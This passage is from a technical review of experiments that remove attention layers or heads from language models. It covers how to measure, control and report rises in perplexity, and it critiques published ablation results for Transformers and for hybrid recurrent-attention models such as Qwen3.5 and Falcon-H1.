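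| Every token suffers | 0.126 | 0.126 | 0.063 | 0.063 | 11.2 |

The failures in the second and third rows can't be distinguished by an average over tokens. In the second row, the model still predicts most of the text as well as before but has lost one specific ability, perhaps repeating a name from earlier in the text. In the third row, its predictions are worse throughout the text.

Percentiles of the change in each correct token's probability would show whether the damage from an attention ablation was concentrated in a few tokens or spread out. They can be calculated from the losses that the procedure has already stored. llama.cpp's *Perplexity*, the documentation for a tool that checks how much compression harms a model, describes output that includes these percentiles. For one 4-bit version of Llama 3 8B, the perplexity ratio was only 1.028 and the median change in probability was close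 to zero, but 1% of tokens lost more than 19 percentage points and another 1% gained more than 12.

### When a model does worse than guessing

A model that gives every token in a vocabulary of V tokens the same probability, 1/V, has a loss of ln V and a perplexity of V on any text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the loss is 11.5 nats.

A perplexity above V means that the model does worse on average than a uniform guess over the vocabulary, so it must give some correct tokens a probability below 1/V. A few confidently wrong predictions can push the perplexity above V even if the model predicts many other tokens well.

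Beyond this point the ratio stops being a measure of dependence. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, work out the loss of a model with random weights, whose raw scores are noise unrelated to the correct token. If the scores have variance s², the loss is approximately:

loss ≈ ln V + s²/2

With a noise variance of 1, perplexity is about 1.6 times V, and with a variance of 4 it is about 7.4 times V. Neither model's scores contain any information about the text, so the gap comes entirely from the size of the noise. Similarly, two ablations that both raise perplexity above V may differ mainly in how extreme the model's wrong scores become, so it is safe to conclude only that both broke the model.

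A normalised score makes the mark easy to see:

share of gap = (L₁ − L₀) / (ln V − L₀)

A share of 0 means no damage, and a share of 1 means the model does no better than if it gave every token equal probability. With a vocabulary of 100,000, a rise in loss from 2 to 5 nats gives a share of 3/9.5, or about 0.32, while the perplexity ratio is 20. Schaeffer and Koyejo show that under common modern training setups an untrained model starts close to ln V, so we can read the share as the fraction of the model's improvement in training that the ablation undid.

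A share well below 1 may still mean that the model is getting no information from earlier text, because a model that has learned only which tokens are common predicts far better than an even guess. Scoring the test text with a simple table of token frequencies gives a more realistic estimate of the perplexity to expect when all context is lost. The share also depends on V, so it should not be used to rank models with different tokenisers.

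### Comparing different models

Differences between tokenisers can distort a comparison of two models' rises in perplexity, because perplexity is calculated per token. Suppose a text of 4,000 bytes is 1,000 tokens long for one model and 800 for another, and ablation raises each model's total loss on it by 400 nats. Loss per token rises by 0.40 nats for the first model and 0.50 for the second, so their perplexities rise by factors of 1.49 and 1.65.

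Counting by bytes removes this difference. The formula that *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives for converting a loss to bits per byte also works for a rise in loss:

rise in bits per byte = (tokens / bytes) × (L₁ − L₀) / ln 2

Both models in the example get worse by 0.14 bits per byte. The conversion helps, but Schaeffer and Koyejo show that scores still depend on the tokeniser. On English web text, models that give every token equal probability score best in bits per byte with a vocabulary of about 24,000, though none of them has learned anything. If ablation pushes two models close to this kind of even guessing, their tokenisers will largely determine their scores.

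Context length affects comparisons because attention and recurrence benefit differently from more text. In *Uncheatable Eval*, Tan, Li and Shen (2026) measured how well models predict newly published scientific papers. They used a compression rate, which is the size of a text under an ideal encoding based on the model's predictions, as a percentage of its original size. Between the first and second kilobyte of each paper, the purely recurrent model RWKV7-G1J-7.2B did better than the Transformer Qwen3-8B by 0.067 percentage points. Between the 16th and 32nd kilobyte, it did worse by 0.367 points. This is only indirect evidence, because the two models differ in more than their token mixers, but it suggests that short windows can make attention look less necessary than it is in long documents. Running the test at two or three context lengths would show whether this holds for the model being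 tested.

A model may also have seen the test text in training. *Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed* (2025) tested the effect of this by adding books that contain test sentences to the training data. The perplexity of those sentences fell, and it fell most in the largest model, which had 6.9 billion parameters.

Baselines can be hard to interpret, as results for Qwen3.5-0.8B and Falcon-H1-0.5B show. Borobia and colleagues report WikiText-2 perplexities of 7.6 for Qwen and 5.6 for Falcon, which makes Falcon look clearly better. But Tan and colleagues found that Qwen did better on newly published English encyclopedia text, with a compression rate of 10.23% compared with 10.53% for Falcon. Different tokenisers could explain the reversal, since only the compression rate is measured by bytes, but earlier exposure to WikiText-2 or differences between the two sets of articles could also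 explain it.

Using the same text before and after ablation does not fully correct for the model having seen that text in training. A memorised passage starts with an unusually low loss, and ablation may disrupt recall more than ordinary prediction. Hu acknowledges that *War and Peace* may have been in the training data and limits the conclusions to that text. The best remedy is to test on text published after the model's training data ends.

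### Matched random controls

Removing any six layers from a 24-layer model will do damage. A matched random control removes the same number of randomly chosen units by the same method, to estimate how much damage to expect from the number removed alone.

For their random controls, Borobia and colleagues drew layers from Qwen3.5-0.8B, and in Falcon-H1-0.5B they drew from the attention and SSM paths together. These controls allow a fair comparison with removing an arbitrary part of the model, but they overlap with the target. Six random layers of Qwen3.5-0.8B include an average of 1.5 of its six attention layers. The overlap is greater for larger removals. Any 18 of the 24 layers include at least 12 of the 18 recurrent ones, so a random control for the recurrent pathway removes at least two thirds of that pathway.

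A control for attention can avoid the overlap by using only recurrent layers. These should be at similar depths to the attention layers, because a layer near the start of a model may matter much more than one near the end. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, picking one of the three recurrent layers in each of the six groups gives 729 possible controls with nearly the same spread of depths as the attention layers. If the main test replaces only the attention module's output with its mean, the control should do the same to the recurrent module and leave the feed-forward part running.

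Attention is the only kind of token mixer in a pure Transformer, so random controls work for removing some of the attention heads or layers, but not for removing all of them.

Random removal matches the number of units but not the size of the change to the model's internal values. To control for size, Hu removed one part of an update and scaled what remained back to the original length. Perplexity still rose by 2.8%, compared with 2.9% without the scaling, so the smaller size of the update was not the main cause of the rise.

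### How many trials, and how to average them

Borobia and colleagues used three to five random trials, which is too few for perplexity because the result can depend heavily on which layers are drawn. One of their five random removals of six layers from Qwen3.5-0.8B included the first layer and gave a perplexity of 204,370, while the other four averaged about 350. A random set of six layers out of 24 has a one-in-four chance of including the first, so the chance of missing it in every trial is 42% with three trials, 24% with five and 0.3% with twenty.

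More trials also strengthen the evidence from ranking the attention removal against the random removals. If attention layers were no different from the layers in the control, the chance that removing them would do less damage than all n random removals would be 1/(n + 1). With five trials that chance is one in six, which is weak evidence, and lowering it to one in twenty takes 19 trials. Each trial needs only one more pass over the text, so 20 is a sensible minimum, and 100 is often practical for a small model.

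The mean perplexity of the five trials was 41,154, which is far from the result of any single trial. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so one very bad trial can dominate the mean. Averaging the losses first and then taking the exponential gives at most about 1,250. The median is better still when a single trial is extreme, and with an odd number of trials, the median trial is the same whether results are measured as loss in nats or as perplexity. Neither summary replaces a list or plot of the individual results, because a control with one catastrophic trial in five is itself a finding about the model.

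To calculate perplexity across windows and documents, Magnusson and colleagues add up the negative log-probabilities of all the tokens, divide by the number of tokens and take the exponential once, at the end. Averaging the perplexities of separate windows or documents would give the hardest passages too much weight.

### Confidence intervals over documents

A test on 100,000 tokens has fewer than 100,000 independent observations. Tokens in the same document share a topic, a style and often the same names, so an ablation that hurts one prediction is likely to hurt others nearby. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the example of a reading test with many questions about each passage, where treating the passages rather than the questions as independent made the standard error about three times as large.

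For perplexity the natural unit is the document. Let Dₐ be the total rise in loss over document a, nₐ the number of tokens scored in it, and N the total number of tokens. The average rise is R = Σ Dₐ / N. Miller's formula for paired, grouped data then becomes:

standard error = (1/N) × √( Σₐ (Dₐ − nₐR)² )

The 95% interval for the rise R is R plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, and exponentiating both ends gives an interval for the perplexity ratio. If R is 1.20 nats with an interval from 1.10 to 1.30, the ratio is 3.32 with an interval from 3.00 to 3.67. The bootstrap is an alternative. It involves drawing whole documents at random with replacement, recalculating R, and repeating this a thousand times or more. The interval is then the middle 95% of the results.

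Measuring the rise in each document, instead of comparing two separate perplexities, makes the interval much narrower when the effect is small. For an 8-bit version of Llama 3 8B, llama.cpp lists a perplexity of 6.234 with an uncertainty of 0.038, but a difference from the original model of 0.0027 with an uncertainty of 0.0010. Most of the uncertainty in each perplexity comes from how hard the text is, which is the same for both versions. The advantage shrinks as the damage grows and the two sets of losses become less alike.

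WikiText-2 is a poor choice for these intervals because its test set has only 62 documents, and a few long or unusual articles can dominate the result, as *zip2zip++* notes. A few hundred shorter documents would be better, and Tan and colleagues use 500 for each kind of text. To check a ranking of layers, Garcia suggests adding a second batch of prompts as large as the first and collecting more if the order changes. The same check works for a ranking of ablations.

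A confidence interval computed across documents measures only how much the result varies with the choice of text. It doesn't include the variation across random controls, which needs to be reported separately, or show whether another model trained in the same way would give the same result.

### What to state with the result

Someone else should be able to repeat the measurement and judge it from the published details. They need:

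- the exact model version, its vocabulary size and the number format used to run it;
- the text, its publication date, the number of documents and tokens, and any known overlap with the training data;
- the context length, the stride and how the code treats the first token and resets the model's memory;
- which units the hook changed, whether any feed-forward parts went with them, and what replaced the output;
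- the source of any stored means or fitted constants;
- the loss before and during ablation, the rise in nats and the perplexity ratio, with an interval over documents;
- the loss after removing the hook;
- ln V and the share of the gap, with a clear warning if the loss is above ln V;
- percentiles of the change per token;
- how the random controls were drawn, how many there were and the result of each.

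The baseline perplexity must come from the same code as the ablated result. Garcia's baselines differ slightly between sets of experiments, so each rise there is measured against the baseline from its own set. Using a published perplexity as the baseline could add an error larger than the effect being measured.

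## Results in Transformers

Theory partly predicts the effect of removing all the attention from a Transformer, but it is much less useful for predicting the effect of removing only some of it. Researchers have found that they can remove a surprising number of attention layers before a model's predictions get much worse.

### The floor without attention

When zeros or constants replace every attention output, each prediction can depend only on the current token and perhaps its position. GPT-2 retains position information because it adds a position vector to each token's embedding before the first layer. Llama models encode position inside the attention calculation, so the replacement removes that information too.

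A model in this state makes the same prediction every time the same token comes up. Let p(b|a) be how often token b really follows token a, and let q(b|a) be the probability that the ablated model gives it. Leaving position aside, the expected loss splits into two parts:

expected loss = H(next | current) + Σₐ p(a) × KL(p(·|a) ‖ q(·|a))

The model's expected loss without attention has two parts. The first is the conditional entropy, which is the loss of a perfect predictor that sees only the current token. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the extra loss from predicting with the wrong probabilities. This divergence is never negative, so the expected loss cannot fall below the conditional entropy, however good the model was before attention was removed.

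Suppose that "York" follows "New" half the time, "Jersey" follows it the other half, and the earlier text always shows which is coming. An intact model can have a loss close to zero here. Without attention, the model's lowest possible average loss is 0.69 nats, reached by giving each word a probability of one half. If it gives "York" 0.9 and "Jersey" 0.1 instead, its average loss is 1.20 nats, which is 0.51 above the minimum. Real ablated models are likely to have a loss well above the minimum, because they were not trained to predict from one token.

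Counting pairs of adjacent tokens gives a lower and an upper estimate of the floor, which is the lowest expected loss a predictor can reach using only the current token. The lower estimate is the conditional entropy of the next token given the current one, computed from pair counts in the test text. No such predictor can achieve a lower loss on that text, but the estimate is too low because many tokens appear only once in a short text, which makes their successors look certain. The upper estimate is the expected loss of a table of pair frequencies from a large separate collection, which is at or above the floor.

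Switching off all attention in a Transformer cuts off all earlier text, and much of the rise in loss reflects how useful context is for predicting language. A hybrid's recurrent layers still carry earlier tokens forward when attention is off, so its loss could in principle stay the same. Switching off attention in a hybrid therefore tests whether the recurrent layers can supply what the model needs from earlier text. This difference limits what can be learned about hybrids from a Transformer such as Qwen2.5, which Borobia and colleagues used as a control. Partial removals are more informative in a Transformer because some context still gets through.

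### Single heads

Early studies removed individual heads. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig, 2019) found that some layers needed only one head.

Ryu (2023), in *Plausibility Processing in Transformer Language Models*, zeroed each of the 144 attention heads in the smallest GPT-2, one at a time, and measured the model's perplexity on "The Money Box", a 41-sentence story by Hans Christian Andersen. The intact model had a perplexity of 5.47. For about 95% of the heads, removal changed perplexity by less than 0.1, but removing one head in the first layer raised it to 7.27.

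These numbers are oddly low for GPT-2 because Ryu defines perplexity as the average loss in bits, without taking the exponential. By the usual definition, perplexity rose from about 44 to 154, a factor of 3.5, or a rise in loss of 1.25 nats. For most heads, perplexity changed by at most about 7%.

Removing the same head also had a large effect on sentences that test whether a noun suits a verb, such as a plate or a letter that a butler shattered. The loss at the verb rose by 2.79 bits on average. Removing 18 random heads raised it by only 1.89 bits, averaged over 100 draws, and about one draw in eight would have included this head by chance. Ryu concludes that the head supports next-word prediction in general. However, zero ablation cannot show whether the head supplied information or a constant that later layers need, and a single short story is a small sample of text.

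An important head in one model may have no counterpart in another model of the same design. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained small GPT-like models from different random starting weights, training most designs 50 times. They called a head stable if the other runs had a head with a similar attention pattern in the same layer. In one eight-layer model, average stability fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth.

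Bali and colleagues then zeroed each head in one run and measured the change in perplexity on 100 short prompts. In later layers, zeroing the less stable heads tended to change perplexity more than zeroing others in the same layer. The correlations were small and noisy, and many of these layers had only eight heads, where a correlation must exceed about 0.7 in size to be statistically significant. The result is weak evidence about which heads matter, but the instability itself is a good reason not to apply one trained model's ranking of heads to another.

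### Whole attention layers

Removing attention from whole layers saves computation, so most of the evidence comes from engineers trying to make models faster. He, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters in Transformers?*, scored each attention layer by how much it changes the direction of the residual stream:

importance = 1 − cosine similarity(h, h + attention(h))

They removed the lowest-scoring attention layers all at once and left every feed-forward layer running, which is zero ablation with the hook correctly placed. They measured average accuracy on mostly multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, which covers school and professional subjects.

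Llama-3-8B has 32 attention layers. Its average accuracy was 67.6% with all of them, 67.4% with eight removed and 65.8% with twelve removed. It then fell to 55.4% with sixteen removed and 38.6% with twenty removed, at which point its MMLU score was no better than guessing. Removing half of the attention layers had much less effect on Llama-3-70B, whose average fell only from 75.1% to 73.3% with 40 of its 80 removed.

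Removing feed-forward parts lowered accuracy much more than removing attention layers. The full Llama-2-13B model scored 68.2%, compared with 68.1% without eight attention layers, 61.9% without eight feed-forward parts and 60.7% without eight whole layers. He et al. chose each set separately, so the sets may not match in depth, but the results suggest that losing the feed-forward parts can cause most of the drop in accuracy from removing whole layers.

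Other teams found similar redundancy. *Attention Is All You Need But You Don't Need All Of It* (2024) reports that removing a third of the attention layers from a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model lowered average performance by 1.8%. In *Entropy-Based Block Pruning for Efficient Large Language Models* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B kept more than 95% of its performance without 12 of its 32 attention layers.

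The effect of removing attention also depends on the task. *Attend First, Consolidate Later* (2024) describes skipping attention in only the top layers. Models often still performed well on questions about capital cities, on reading comprehension and on news articles, but fell to chance on mathematical exercises. The paper suggests that every token in such an exercise is critical to the answer, so the model has to keep using attention through the top layers.

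The journal version of the 2024 work, *Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026), attributes the redundancy to sparse attention patterns, token vectors that have become too similar, and small attention outputs. It reports the redundancy even in models with random weights. These models cannot predict text even with their attention layers, so this finding can only concern how little the layers change their input, not whether a trained model can predict without them.

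### Perplexity as attention layers are removed

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions can hide damage, because the right answer only has to score higher than the wrong ones. Saikumar and Varghese (2025), in *GatePrune*, measured both accuracy and perplexity. They ranked attention layers from the weights alone, by the size of the product of the query and key matrices:

score = ‖W_Q W_Kᵀ‖

When this product is small, the attention weights are nearly equal and the layer can hardly pick out particular tokens. Across the 40 attention layers of the first LLaMA-13B, the ranking had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the rise in perplexity from removing each layer alone.

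The intact LLaMA-13B had a perplexity of about 5.10 on WikiText-2. Zeroing the attention in the seven lowest-ranked layers raised it to 5.37, ten layers to 5.60 and sixteen layers to 6.93. Perplexity rose sharply beyond sixteen of the 40 layers. With sixteen zeroed, the loss had already risen by 0.31 nats, while average accuracy on seven benchmarks had fallen by only 1.2 percentage points. Choosing sixteen layers with He and colleagues' cosine score gave nearly the same accuracy but clearly worse text prediction, with a perplexity of about 8.6 and a loss 0.52 nats above the intact model's.

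Choosing layers at random was far worse, as the results for Llama-3.1-8B show:

| Attention layers removed, of 32 | Lowest cosine scores | Lowest *GatePrune* scores | Random layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.35 | 6.30 | 6.51 |
| 4 | 6.83 | 6.67 | 8.11 |
| 7 | 7.39 | 7.74 | 14.59 |
| 10 | 9.79 | 11.55 | 54.51 |
| 13 | 16.48 | 15.65 | 98.55 |

The random figures are averages over three runs, so one unlucky choice of layers could account for much of the largest averages. Even so, the gap between 7.39 and 14.59 with seven layers removed shows that the effect depends heavily on which layers are removed, not only on how many.

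Most of the attention layers that can be removed with little rise in perplexity are late in the model. In the second LLaMA-13B, the sixteen that *GatePrune* removes are layers 23 to 36, 38 and 39. Saikumar and Varghese's explanation, which they call the attention suppression hypothesis, is that late attention layers learn during training to make their outputs small. In the models they measured, the attention output was larger than the vector it was added to in early layers, but only a small fraction of its size in late ones. Removing the same number of layers from the very end harmed the model more, so depth alone does not explain which layers can be removed.

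Saikumar and Varghese also tested whether layers that seem redundant in short texts become necessary in long ones. They removed attention layers from Llama-3.1-8B and measured its perplexity on whole books. Removing four layers raised perplexity by about 6% with contexts of both 4,000 and 64,000 tokens. Removing the seven layers that *GatePrune* selected raised it by 20% at 4,000 tokens and 24% at 64,000. The model depended only slightly more on attention in long contexts, although average perplexity on books may not be a sensitive test of retrieval.

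Brief retraining can reverse much of the rise in perplexity. Saikumar and Varghese removed half the attention layers from two 13-billion-parameter models, then trained them for 2,000 steps with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices. Perplexity returned close to its original level. But they trained and tested on WikiText-2, so some of the improvement may have come from learning the style of Wikipedia articles. Garcia controlled for this kind of adaptation after removing whole layers from Qwen3-8B, and found that 200 steps of LoRA reversed 48% to 60% of the resulting rise in perplexity.

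If a little training after some attention layers are removed restores most of the performance, the remaining attention layers can supply most of the information the model needs, and much of the initial rise in perplexity occurred because the rest of the model had not adapted to the removal.

### When removals cost more than their sum

In the Llama-3.1-8B results, removing each further set of three layers raises log-perplexity more than removing the set before. Under the cosine ranking, going from four layers removed to seven adds 0.08 nats, and going from ten to thirteen adds 0.52. Because the ranking removes the least important layers first, later steps would add more even if each layer had its own fixed effect, regardless of which others were removed. The growing increases therefore don't prove that removing some layers makes removing others more harmful.

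A proper check compares the cost of a joint removal with the costs of removing the same layers separately. Garcia did this for three layers of GPT-2-Medium, which has 24:

| Layers removed | Perplexity | Rise in loss (nats) | Sum of separate rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.19 | | |
| 5 | 20.17 | 0.050 | |
| 15 | 20.23 | 0.053 | |
| 13 | 20.43 | 0.063 | |
| 5 and 15 | 21.45 | 0.111 | 0.103 |
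| 5, 13 and 15 | 23.46 | 0.201 | 0.165 |

Removing all three together raised the loss in nats by a modest 22% more than the separate removals combined. Garcia instead compares percentage rises in perplexity, which makes the excess look larger because percentages compound even when the increases in loss only add up.

Another pair of layers in the same model had a much larger effect. A pruning method that tests each layer separately picked layers 2 and 3 as the least important. Removing layer 3 alone raised perplexity by 5.3%, but removing both raised it by 63.2%. If removing layer 2 alone raises perplexity about as much as removing layer 3, the combined increase was nearly six times what the separate results predict. A version of the method that measures again after each removal chose layer 14 after removing layer 3, and perplexity rose by only 11.7%.

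Damage does not always grow this way. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the least damaging single layer raised the loss by 0.09 nats. Removing five layers, chosen one after another with a new measurement each time, raised it by 0.45 nats, about five times as much. Each of the other four layers would presumably have raised the loss by at least 0.09 nats if removed alone, so the combined increase was little or no more than the sum of the separate increases.

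All these tests removed whole layers, including their feed-forward parts, so they are only indirect evidence about attention. The same comparison for attention alone needs one run per layer and one with attention removed from all layers. The loss in that last run cannot be below the floor. So if the increases in loss from removing each layer's attention separately add up to less than the gap between the intact loss and the floor, removing attention from all layers must raise the loss by more than their sum.

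### Why many layers can go but attention cannot

Different attention layers, like different heads, may carry the same information. If any one of three layers is enough for the model to predict whether "York" or "Jersey" comes next, removing one or two doesn't raise the loss on that word, but removing all three raises it by at least 0.69 nats. Bali and colleagues mention a related possibility, backup circuits that a model uses only when the main one fails.

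Information also stays in the residual stream after an attention layer adds it. If early layers have already gathered what a prediction needs from the preceding text, late feed-forward layers can process it without further attention. This fits the finding that removing late attention layers raises perplexity the least. It also explains why perplexity can rise only slightly when all the late attention layers are removed together, but rises a lot when all attention is removed, since only then does the information never reach the residual stream.

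Errors can also build up. Each removal slightly changes the input to every later layer, and Garcia suggests that this makes further removals more damaging. This can happen even if the removed layers carried none of the same information.

These explanations are compatible, and we can't tell from a rise in perplexity which of them applies. Under any of them, a model could lose many attention layers with little rise in perplexity and still fail when it loses the rest.

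### What "dependent" should mean

A pure Transformer depends on attention by design, so calling a particular one "dependent on attention" adds little without stating how much attention the experimenter removed, which layers were affected, and what replaced them. Removing seven attention layers from Llama-3.1-8B can make it look robust or fragile, depending on how the experimenter chooses them.

Which layers seem removable depends on how they are ranked. When Garcia removed three layers from Qwen3-8B, perplexity rose by 10.2% when the swapping test chose the layers, 48.1% when the overwriting test chose them, and 17.2% in a random control. The overwriting test, though a plausible measure of redundancy, therefore did worse than random choice. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy in Large Language Models* compares three families of models and finds that which layers look removable also depends on the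 goal used to choose them, and it suggests that a universal ranking may not exist.

Training affects the result too. *Don't Drop Dropout* reports that models trained with layer dropout, which skips random layers during training, are more robust when layers are removed later. Two models could therefore predict equally well when intact but differ in how much they depend on each layer.

The most useful result for a Transformer is a plot of how much the loss rises, in nats, as more attention layers are removed. One line shows layers removed in the order of a stated ranking, and the others show random orders. The plot should also include the estimated floor, which is a lower limit on the loss when no attention is left.

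Counting the attention layers removed is a poor way to compare a Transformer with a hybrid, because six layers are less than a fifth of the attention layers in Llama-3.1-8B but all of those in Qwen3.5-0.8B.

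## Results in hybrids trained with both pathways

A hybrid with its attention switched off has to predict with its recurrent pathway alone. The fullest results on how well hybrids do this come from *Functional Component Ablation Reveals Specialization Patterns in Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, March 2026). The three researchers removed each pathway in turn from two small hybrids. They later revised the paper under the title *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, with more cautious conclusions.

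### Perplexity without each pathway

Borobia and colleagues skipped whole layers in Qwen3.5-0.8B, zeroed one branch at a time in Falcon-H1-0.5B, and measured perplexity on WikiText-2:

| Model | Removed | Feed-forward parts also lost | Perplexity | Ratio | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Nothing | 0 of 24 | 7.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Attention (6 layers) | 6 of 24 | 625 | 82 | 4.41 |
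| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Linear attention (18 layers) | 18 of 24 | 268,337 | 35,200 | 10.47 |
| Falcon-H1-0.5B | Nothing | 0 of 36 | 5.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Falcon-H1-0.5B | Attention (36 branches) | 0 of 36 | 17.7 | 3.2 | 1.15 |
| Falcon-H1-0.5B | SSM (36 branches) | 0 of 36 | 295 | 53 | 3.96 |

Removing either pathway made predictions much worse, so each model relied on both pathways. Most benchmark scores also fell steeply, whichever pathway was removed.

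In both models, the loss rose more without the recurrent pathway than without attention. Measured in nats, the rise was 2.4 times as large in Qwen and 3.4 times as large in Falcon, so the asymmetry is stronger in Falcon. In perplexity, the gap looks much larger in Qwen, at 268,337 without the recurrent pathway and 625 without attention, a factor of 429.

The first version of the paper concludes that the recurrent pathway is the "primary language modeling backbone" of both models, with attention in a complementary role. This conclusion has reasonable support in the Falcon results but much less in the Qwen results.

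### Is the recurrent pathway Qwen's backbone?

Removing Qwen's recurrent pathway takes out 18 layers and raises log perplexity by 10.47 nats, or 0.58 nats per layer. Removing its attention takes out 6 layers and raises log perplexity by 4.41 nats, or 0.73 nats per layer. By this measure, an attention layer matters slightly more than a recurrent one.

These averages are rough, because the effects of separate removals rarely sum to the effect of removing everything at once. The total of 10.47 is also unreliable. Qwen's model card lists a vocabulary of 248,320 entries, including padding, so guessing evenly among them would give a perplexity of 248,320, or a loss of 12.42 nats. Without its linear attention (the recurrent pathway), Qwen3.5-0.8B had a perplexity 8% higher than that. As a share of the gap in loss between the intact model and even guessing, the damage is 1.01 for the recurrent pathway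 and 0.42 for attention.

Once a model has broken down this far, removing more layers may not raise the loss much further. If removing only nine recurrent layers had raised Qwen's loss by the same total, the rise would be about 1.16 nats per layer instead of 0.58. We therefore can't tell from the totals which kind of layer matters more.

Another problem is that skipping the 18 recurrent layers also removes their feed-forward parts. This deletes three quarters of the stack, yet the result is attributed to linear attention.

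Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, separated the two effects in the first three layers of Qwen3.5-9B, a larger model of the same family. All three are Gated DeltaNet layers. The researchers tried three changes and measured perplexity on WikiText-2:

| Change to the first three layers | Perplexity | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 | 0 |
| A fitted linear map in their place, applied to each token separately | 44.7 | 1.44 |
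| Token mixers zeroed, feed-forward parts kept | 1,059 | 4.60 |
| Whole layers removed | about 60,000 | 8.64 |

Removing the three layers entirely raised the loss by 8.64 nats, nearly twice as much as zeroing their token mixers. Replacing them with the linear map, which carries nothing from one token to another, raised it by only 1.44 nats. Most of the 8.64 nats therefore came from losing a transformation of each token that later layers depend on and that a linear map can mostly supply. At most 1.44 nats came from losing what the three layers gather from earlier text. Results may differ for later layers, but the experiment shows that skipping layers can greatly overstate a model's dependence on recurrent memory.

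Zamba2-2.7B, another hybrid, has 54 Mamba-2 blocks, and nine of its layers also contain a Transformer block. *Mamba-Shedder* (Muñoz, Yuan and Jain, 2025) removed its components one by one, each time choosing the one whose removal did the least damage, and measured perplexity on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Removing 14 whole Mamba blocks raised perplexity from 4.01 to 15.8, or by 1.37 nats. A second test removed only the SSM module, which holds the recurrent state, and kept the block's convolution and gating. Doing this in 24 blocks raised perplexity to just 5.46, or by 0.31 nats. Because the method picks the least damaging removals first, these results are weak evidence about the effect of losing the whole pathway, but they again show that a recurrent block does much more than carry a state.

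A model can also lose its recurrent memory without collapsing. Hu tested models that have no attention, and freezing their memory updates raised the loss by only about 1.5 nats. Borobia and colleagues used different models and test text, so the numbers are only loosely comparable, but a rise of 10.47 nats is still hard to explain by lost memory alone.

### The random controls

Removing six randomly chosen layers from Qwen3.5-0.8B gave a mean perplexity of 41,154 over five trials, 66 times the 625 from removing the six attention layers. Borobia and colleagues used this ratio to measure redundancy. The ratio for linear attention was only 6.5, so they concluded that attention is far more redundant.

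The figure of 66 rests on the one trial that removed the model's first layer, with a perplexity of 204,370. The comparison with attention changes completely with the way of summarising the five trials:

| Summary of the random trials | Perplexity | Relative to removing attention (625) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the five perplexities | 41,154 | 66 times |
| Exponential of the mean loss | at most about 1,250 | at most 2 times |
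| Mean of the four trials that kept the first layer | 350 | 0.56 times |

The last row is the fairest comparison because it keeps Qwen's first layer in both conditions. That layer uses linear attention, so removing the attention layers never removes it. Removing the six attention layers raised the loss by at least 0.58 nats more than removing six random layers did on average. This suggests that attention is harder to do without than an arbitrary six layers. The evidence is weak, because only four random trials kept the first layer, and six layers drawn at random from the other 23 include 1.6 attention layers on average. But it points in the opposite direction from the published claim.

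In the control for linear attention, removing 18 random layers gave a mean perplexity of 1,748,920, compared with 268,337 for removing the 18 linear-attention layers. Both results are worse than uniform guessing, which would give a perplexity equal to the vocabulary size of 248,320, so their ratio of 6.5 does not measure redundancy.

### The first layer

The trial with a perplexity of 204,370 also casts doubt on the comparison between the two pathways. It removed only six layers, yet its loss was 12.23 nats, close to the 12.50 nats from removing all 18 recurrent layers. The first layer is recurrent, so only removing the recurrent pathway removes it. Much of the apparent difference between Qwen's pathways may therefore be a difference between its first layer and all the others. One extra run that keeps the first layer and removes the other 17 recurrent layers would test this.

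The first recurrent layer is unusually important in other hybrids as well. When Zeng and colleagues zeroed only that layer's token mixer in models from the Qwen3.5 and Granite 4.0 families, accuracy at looking up a word in a short list fell to 5% or less.

*Hymba* reports a similar result for a parallel hybrid. Its developers switched off either the attention heads or the SSM heads in one layer at a time and tested the model on HellaSwag, where it must pick the most sensible of four endings to a passage. Removing the SSM heads lowered accuracy by 1.1% on average, compared with 0.24% for the attention heads. In the first layer, however, removing the SSM heads lowered accuracy to the level of random guessing.

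That one layer could explain most of the gap between 1.1 and 0.24. Hymba-1.5B has 32 layers and scores 53.55% on HellaSwag, where guessing gives 25%. If this was the model tested and the average includes the first layer, the 28.55-point drop to chance in that layer adds about 0.9 points to the average. Removing the SSM heads from one of the other 31 layers would then lower accuracy by about 0.2 points on average, much like removing attention heads. As with the random controls in Qwen, averaging very unequal cases makes the difference look general.

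The first recurrent layer seems to supply something that varies with the text. If its output were mostly constant, zero ablation might exaggerate its importance, but *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) makes this less likely. It replaced heads in Hymba-1.5B with their mean outputs, and replacing the Mamba head in the first layer still caused the largest drop on every task that drew on stored knowledge. The attention heads seemed to matter more on tasks that required information from the prompt. The linear-map experiment in Qwen3.5-9B suggests that much of what the first recurrent layer supplies concerns the current token, which the layer converts into a form that later layers can use.

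### Early, middle and late layers

Borobia and colleagues also removed one component from one layer at a time and measured the drop in benchmark accuracy instead of the rise in perplexity. In Qwen, accuracy dropped most when the component was removed from the first layer. Among the attention layers, the first two and the last had the largest effects. In Falcon, removing the SSM branch of the first layer caused the largest drop, and removing either branch from a late layer had almost no effect.

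They then removed each branch from a third of Falcon's layers at once. On MMLU, where guessing gives 0.25, the intact model scored 0.568:

| Third of the layers | Without SSM | Without attention |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.255 | 0.278 |
| Middle | 0.454 | 0.441 |
| Late | 0.538 | 0.553 |

The depth at which a branch was removed affected the score far more than which branch it was. Within each third, the scores for the two branches differed by at most 0.023, while the scores for the early and late thirds differed by about 0.28. Perplexity might show a larger difference between the branches, as it did for the whole pathways, but the paper does not give perplexities for the thirds. Mathematics did not follow the same pattern with depth, as the GSM8K score fell to zero when attention was removed from the middle third.

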